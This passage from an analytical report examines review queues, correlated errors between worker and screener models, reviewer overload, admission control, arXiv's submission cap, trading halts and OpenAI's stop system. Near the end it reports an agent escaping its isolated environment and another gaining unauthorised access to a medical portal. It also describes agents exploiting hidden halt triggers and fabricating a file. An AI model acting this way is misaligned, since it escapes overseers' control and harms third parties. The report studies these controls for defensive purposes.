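| 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

A longer queue raises the threshold, much as it did for Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer, who let riskier drafts pass unread when busy. Unreliability lowers the threshold, because the same score now means a higher expected loss. But an unreliable spell also brings more referrals, which makes each place in the queue more valuable and raises the threshold again. If D rises from 6 to 14 during the spell, the two effects cancel out and the threshold stays at 0.40.

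Wang and Rachev prove that unreliability lowers the threshold if the added cost of errors always outweighs the added cost of delay. The thresholds they computed in their simulation also fell, although the simulation does not clearly meet this condition, because the cost of errors is zero in both states for a case with a score of 0.

The model thus separates uncertainty about one case, which the score expresses, from uncertainty about whether the scores are still reliable. It assumes the controller always knows the algorithm's current reliability. In practice, an operator has to infer it from errors that may be discovered much later.

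| Rule | Average cost | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Threshold responds to the queue | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Threshold responds to the queue and reliability | 26.05 | 2.54% |

Wang and Rachev emphasise the 55% saving over the fixed threshold, but that threshold was a weak baseline. It left an average of only 0.22 cases in the queue, compared with about six under the other rules, which suggests that it hardly used the experts. Comparing the two rules that respond to the queue is more informative. Accounting for the algorithm's reliability lowered the average cost by only about 4%, but cut severe errors by 45%.

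The paper gives the experts' total capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, but five experts who each handle 1.2 can manage only 6. Both figures are below the 10 cases that arrive each minute. In the model, experts are always right and never tire.

### When worker and screener miss the same faults

Lin and Zhang assume that the screener has a fixed chance of catching each bad output, but a screener may fail on exactly the tasks that the worker got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike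 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

The pattern extends to recent models acting as judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges that are each right 92% of the time, that correlation means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

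As with the simulated traders, correlated errors limit how much each additional screener helps. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were only as informative as about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time on the main set of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

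Those studies compare judges with each other or models with other models on the same questions. Two others test the link between worker and screener directly. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that models tended to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. The more a wrong solution resembled the checking model's own, the more likely the model was to accept it. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images without being told where the answers came from. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it was their own.

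Suppose the 30% false acceptance rate in the earlier example comes from tests on other models' errors, and the team then uses one model as both worker and screener. The table uses the lowest and highest of the six odds ratios.

| Screener | Bad outputs accepted | Reviews per completed task | Attempts per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Different model | 30% | 1.25 | 2.08 |
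| Same model, lowest odds ratio | 50% | 1.42 | 2.08 |
| Same model, highest odds ratio | 79% | 1.65 | 2.08 |

In the worst case, the workers make 25% more attempts and the number of human reviews falls by about 1%. Results from medical images may not generalize well to other kinds of work, but the example shows why the screener's error rates need to be measured on the workers it will check.

Even with a different model, the benefit may be small. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 code changes written by agents. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. The largest model, Opus, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model accepted a smaller share at any setting. Across all settings, the three models accepted 59% of the wrong changes and rejected 9%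 of the correct ones.

Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six such changes is wrong. At that rate, a screener with the reviewers' average error rates would lower human reviews per completed task only from 1.20 to 1.13 and raise worker attempts from 1.20 to 1.31. The reviewers may have been more accurate than those error rates suggest, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may have checked something the task did not require.

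Choosing a different model does not guarantee improvement either. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the second model could change the code as well as comment on it. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 26 of Codex GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke 5 that worked. With the roles reversed, Codex repaired 3 of Claude's and broke 13. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), based on 900 review sessions, found no advantage in using a small model from another company over having a model review its own work. An operator may therefore have to choose between a strong screener that misses the same errors as the worker and a weaker one that misses more errors for other reasons.

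Errors can also persist from one attempt to the next. If workers are right 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% on the other half, the average is still 60%. But without a screener, an average task takes 2.22 attempts instead of 1.67, because the hard tasks fail repeatedly. The screener's errors can also persist. If it rejects every good solution to a particular task, more attempts won't help unless a good solution bypasses the screener.

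### Completed work and rare serious errors

The final reviewer in Lin and Zhang's network is perfect, so the network never releases a bad output. The only downsides are extra work and unfinished tasks. Real reviewers miss errors, so the policy that completes the most tasks may not be the safest.

Suppose the reviewers in the earlier example miss 20% of the bad outputs they see. Adding a screener then cuts the share of released outputs that are bad from about 12% to about 5%. But reviewers who see fewer bad outputs may come to trust the screener and check less carefully. If they miss more than about 53% of the bad outputs that reach them, the share of released outputs that are bad will be higher than it was without the screener.

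If reviewers make mistakes, the screener may also be useful when there are plenty of them. Lin and Zhang recommend bypassing it in that case because it slows production, but a team worried about serious errors might keep it as a second check, since this is when the team has the most capacity for the extra work.

Rare faults barely affect average error rates. Suppose 10,000 outputs include 4,000 bad ones, of which 10 are serious. A screener that misses all ten serious faults and 30% of the others has an overall false acceptance rate of 30.2%. The number of completed tasks would barely change, so neither figure would alert the operator. Wang and Rachev's model includes the cost of errors, but it minimises average cost. A rare disaster therefore affects the rule only through its estimated probability and cost, and both are hard to estimate for something that has seldom happened.

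A screener can also notice a serious fault without stopping it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used simulated customer conversations to study an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated gate failed none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Some of the faults they found across the study involved customers' allergies or orders placed without clear confirmation.

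The AI judge had flagged many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate still passed all 220. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule, and the judge's scores had no effect on it. Of the judge's 114 notes about order confirmation or cart contents, 113 ended up under "brand voice" because the scoring form had no category for such faults.

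## What can keep such a system within its limits?

An operator can adjust five quantities: how strongly the parts of the system respond to one another, how long they take to respond, how much work arrives for review, how much of it people can review, and how many links there are between agents. The table groups the main controls by the quantity they change.

| Quantity | Examples of controls | Failure addressed | Main cost |
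|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of response | Slower agents, smaller corrections, spending limits | Overshoot and panic orders | Slow reaction to real changes |
| Delay | Automatic alarms, smaller review batches | Oscillation and late intervention | False alarms and computing power for monitoring |
| Arrivals | Admission control, tiers of risk, AI screeners | Overloaded reviewers | Idle agents, or faults in work nobody reads |
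| Review capacity | More reviewers, a maximum load for each | Long waits and hurried checks | Wages and slower output |
| Links between agents | Limits on which agents can read or message one another | Errors and habits that spread by copying | Useful discoveries spread less too |

Removing links between agents can stop a reinforcing loop from growing. Suppose each of twelve agents reads the work of the other eleven and copies an error it finds there with probability 0.2. One mistaken agent then misleads 2.2 others on average, and the error spreads. If only three agents read each agent's work, the average is 0.6 and the error usually dies out.

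Blocking messages may not be enough, because agents also affect one another through shared files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label showing who created each file, and on what evidence, would reduce this kind of influence while still letting agents share files.

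### A framework for overloaded reviewers

Reid and colleagues work at Australia's Gradient Institute and wrote their framework for the Australian government in August 2026. It includes several measures for keeping human review from becoming a formality:

- The operator sets a maximum load for each reviewer, by tier of risk and period of time. If work exceeds it, the operator slows the system, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers.
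- Automatic rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. People review actions that are high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar.
- Reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools or roll back its actions.
- The operator plants known errors among the items for approval and counts how many the reviewers catch.

A limit on reviewers' workload protects them only if it is based on the effort reviews require. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a limit of ten pull requests a day would have allowed far more reading after the increase. A limit in minutes avoids this problem, but someone has to estimate how long a careful review takes.

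Sorting items into risk tiers saves reviewers the most time but leaves the most items unread. A team with 480 minutes a day to review 80 items can spend 6 minutes on each. If 60 of them skip human review, the team can spend 24 minutes on each of the other 20. But if one in 200 of the skipped items is dangerous and misclassified, a dangerous item gets through about every three days. Sorting items one at a time can also miss a series of small actions that are harmful only in combination.

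The authority to reverse an agent's actions is also limited. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation or sent it data, the agent's owner cannot undo this alone.

Reid and colleagues' framework supports these measures with reasoning, not trials. They cite research on the problem, including automation bias and fatigue, but no test of a load limit, a system of tiers or a power to stop agents. They say their controls "could in principle" work and do not prescribe any. They also had little practical experience to draw on, because the companies they consulted rarely connected agents on purpose.

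### What three warning signs reveal

Reid and colleagues recommend tracking several figures to see whether reviewers are coping, including queue age, override rate and the detection rate for planted errors. Each of these three can mislead an operator who looks at it on its own.

Queue age is how long items have been waiting for review. It rises when work arrives faster than reviewers finish it, but the average can fall when a backlog starts to grow. If ten items have waited three days each and 90 new ones arrive, the average age drops from 3 days to 0.3, although the queue is ten times as long. The age of the oldest item does not drop when new items arrive, but both figures look good if reviewers approve everything without reading it.

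The override rate is the share of agents' decisions that reviewers reject or change. A sudden rise can mean that an agent has become worse or reviewers have become stricter. A low rate is hard to interpret. For example, the rate is 8% if agents are wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, but it is also 8% if agents are wrong 40% of the time and reviewers catch only 20% of the errors.

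Planted errors can help an operator tell whether reviewers rarely override the agents because the work is good or because they miss mistakes. The operator knows which errors were planted, so they can measure the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers never reject good work and catch real errors as often as planted ones, dividing the override rate by that share gives the agents' error rate. For example, if reviewers override 8% of the work, then 10% of it is wrong if they catch 80% of planted errors, and 40% is wrong if they catch 20%.

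Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, or reviewers may learn to recognise them. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can keep reviewers more alert than they would otherwise be. Small tests give imprecise estimates. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A test with familiar kinds of error also cannot show whether reviewers would notice an unfamiliar one.

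Reid and colleagues suggest a further test with real past cases. Reviewers with plenty of time first identify the wrong decisions, and the operator then compares these with the ones reviewers catch under a normal workload. The difference estimates how many errors reviewers miss because of their workload.

### One burst of work, with and without admission control

Admission control lets agents start new work only while the review queue is below a set length. Lin and Zhang's routing policy had a similar rule, and without it the queues in their simulation kept growing.

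The invented team again has 480 minutes a day for reviews and repairs and receives 80 items a day. Reviewers usually spend four minutes on each item, but they spend a minute less for every 40 items in their queue. One morning a failed test triggers all the agents, which creates 120 extra items. Without admission control, all 120 join the queue at once. With a limit of 40, the rest wait as requests that no agent has started. The figures for waiting work include these requests.

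| Working days after the burst | Waiting, no control | Minutes per review | Waiting, with control | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1.0 | 120 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 130 | 0.7 | 112 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 170 | 0 | 97 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 223 | 0 | 82 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 357 | 0 | 43 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 490 | 0 | 10 | 3.8 |

The reviewers and the incoming work are the same in both cases. With three-minute reviews, the team finishes about 88 items a day and clears the backlog in about 17 days. Without the limit, hurried reviews lead to the same collapse as before. By the third day, an error gets through on 30% of items without the limit, compared with about 8% with it.

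The limit has to be low enough to take effect before the tipping point. With 100 items in the queue, reviewers spend a minute and a half on each and the team finishes only about 79 a day. A limit of 100 would therefore keep the queue at 100 while the unstarted requests grew without end. If the limit is very low, reviewers may run out of work while agents prepare the next item.

Admission control also delays urgent requests unless the operator lets them go first. It cannot help for long if people keep asking for more than the team can review, because the backlog moves to the list of requests. But cancelling a request before an agent starts it wastes less work than discarding a finished change. The operator has to count the waiting requests too, because queue age excludes them and may stay low while people wait weeks for an agent to begin.

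### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, after a check by volunteer moderators. In September 2026 it received 40,363 submissions, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support requests. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

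The cap limits only how many papers each person submits, so the total can still rise with the number of submitters. At two papers each, 21,076 people are enough to reach October's total.

Suppose 34,000 people submit one paper a month and 1,000 submit six, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two per person removes 4,000 papers. If 6,000 new people then submit one paper each, the total rises to 42,000 even though everyone obeys the rule.

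A paper with several authors counts only against the limit of the one who uploads it, so co-authors can also get around the limit by taking turns to upload. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this. In the example, the limit removes no papers if each of the 1,000 busiest submitters has two co-authors with unused allowances.

Submissions might have risen further in October without the cap, so that month's record does not prove that the cap had no effect. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives the September 2025 figure as 26,646, so submissions grew by an average of about 3.5% a month over the following year. They rose 4.4% from September to October 2026, but October is a day longer, so submissions per day rose only about 1%. One month of data is too little to separate the cap's effect from ordinary variation.

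The cap could also reduce moderators' workload even if total submissions rise. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors sends many poor papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. The cap might lead those authors to send fewer. But productive researchers with good papers have to wait or ask someone else to submit.

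Naito proposes limiting the reviewers' total load, defined as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes to review. He would estimate that time from features a program can count, such as pages, patent claims and references, so nobody has to judge the content first. Submissions beyond the cap would have to be admitted through another mechanism, such as a waiting period tied to the submitter's identity. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this approach delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. The advantage disappeared in most simulations if the effect on load faded within about six years.

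Naito also lists per-submitter limits among the measures that slow the growth of load. arXiv's experience suggests that such limits work only if the number of submitters does not grow to make up the difference. Likewise, a limit of five open changes per agent does little if anyone can start another agent, or if an agent can start helpers. Reid and colleagues therefore include a platform-wide ceiling on how many such helpers can run at once.

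### Trading halts

A trading halt interrupts a reinforcing loop. When falling prices trigger automatic sales, which push prices down further, a halt stops both the sales and the price changes that would trigger more of them. It also gives buyers time to work out what the asset is worth. But if nothing has changed by the time trading resumes, the loop can start again.

The flash crash of 2010 provides evidence both for and against trading halts. E-mini trading paused for five seconds when there were almost no buyers left, and prices recovered afterwards, though buyers might have returned anyway. Meanwhile, many shares kept falling in the stock market, which had not paused. A halt in one market can also send sellers to another.

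Longer halts have had mixed results. In March 2020, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stopped US share trading for 15 minutes on four days. The index never reached the next threshold, a fall of 13%, but on 16 March it still closed down about 12%.

China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a new rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index hit the first limit on 4 January and again on 7 January, and both times it hit the second within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days.

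Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it. If trading stops for the day once prices fall 7%, and they are already down 6%, someone who planned to sell in the afternoon may sell at once to avoid being locked in. Those sales bring the halt closer, which gives others the same reason to hurry. Economists call this the magnet effect. It may explain what happened in China, where the two limits were close together, but investors had other reasons to panic that week, including a falling currency.

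A software team could cause a similar rush by announcing that it will accept no changes after noon. Agents that know about the deadline may submit unfinished work at 11:55, when the reviewers need a rest. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the triggers for automatic limits on shared resources so that agents cannot exploit them. But agents might still infer a trigger after several halts, and secrecy makes planning harder for everyone else.

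### Time to notice and time to stop

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to its AI models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the job can produce no more model output at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop. That instruction can come only after a monitor or person has noticed a problem and a person or program has decided to act.

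An incident two months earlier shows how long those steps can take. An agent in training found a way to contact an outside chatbot from its isolated environment. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. Staff expected an automatic stop, but it did not happen. There was confusion about whether to stop the run, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

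The next table shows how much an invented disturbance would grow in each period if it doubled every ten minutes.

| Period | Length | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the problem to the alert | About 15 minutes | 2.8 times |
| From the alert to the end of the run | About 2.5 hours | About 33,000 times |
| Stopping with Control Room | At most 35 seconds | 1.04 times |

Reducing the 35 seconds to zero, as OpenAI hopes to do, would therefore make little difference in a case like this one. Quicker decisions would help much more. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring picked up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone follows this procedure,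 a pause could come an hour after the first sign. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

No stopping mechanism can help until someone notices the problem, and that can take weeks. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June 2026, and that the company discovered it on 11 August, 54 days later.

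More sensitive alarms would detect problems sooner but stop more harmless work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not said how often it uses Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge how well the system balances speed against false alarms.

### Controls as new feedback loops

The main objection to adding controls is that any control that responds to the system's state can cause the swings it was supposed to prevent, because it is itself a feedback loop with its own strength and delay.

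Suppose reviewers can check 16 changes a day and agents write 30 a day when allowed to work. Each morning, a program stops the agents for the day if more than 20 changes are waiting. If the program uses that morning's count, the backlog swings between 6 and 34 changes. If it uses the previous morning's count, the backlog swings between 0 and 42, and the reviewers run out of work once every six days. A control that acts on an old count can overload reviewers at some times and leave them idle at others, even when they have enough capacity on average.

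One of the framework's recommendations carries this risk. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision to trade and the trade itself, to give people and other agents time to respond. The delay slows a reinforcing loop. But if the agent cannot revise its decision during the delay, its order reaches the market based on old prices. In a balancing loop like Itkin's, this adds lag without weakening the response, which brings the system closer to oscillation. Requiring agents to check the price again just before trading would avoid much of the problem.

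A central control can also link systems that were otherwise separate. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests for model output, so a single fault can stop every research job that depends on it. OpenAI chose this design because jobs would otherwise run with no way to stop them.

One reply to the objection is that some controls, such as a fixed spending limit or maximum price, don't use measurements of the system's state, so they cannot act on old ones. However, as with the supply-chain budgets, a fixed limit may be too tight in one month and too loose in another.

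Better design can also remove much of the delay. In the stop-and-go example, the operator could let an agent start a new change only when a reviewer finishes one. Changes would then arrive at the pace of review, with no daily count to go out of date. Where a control does need measurements, the operator can make smaller corrections the longer the delay is, then test the system by deliberately disturbing it and checking whether the swings shrink.

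A third approach is to avoid depending on any one control. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including isolation, monitoring and training for safer behaviour, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. This works best if the layers fail for different reasons. A monitor and a reviewer who both rely on an agent's written explanation of its actions may miss the same problem if the explanation is incomplete.
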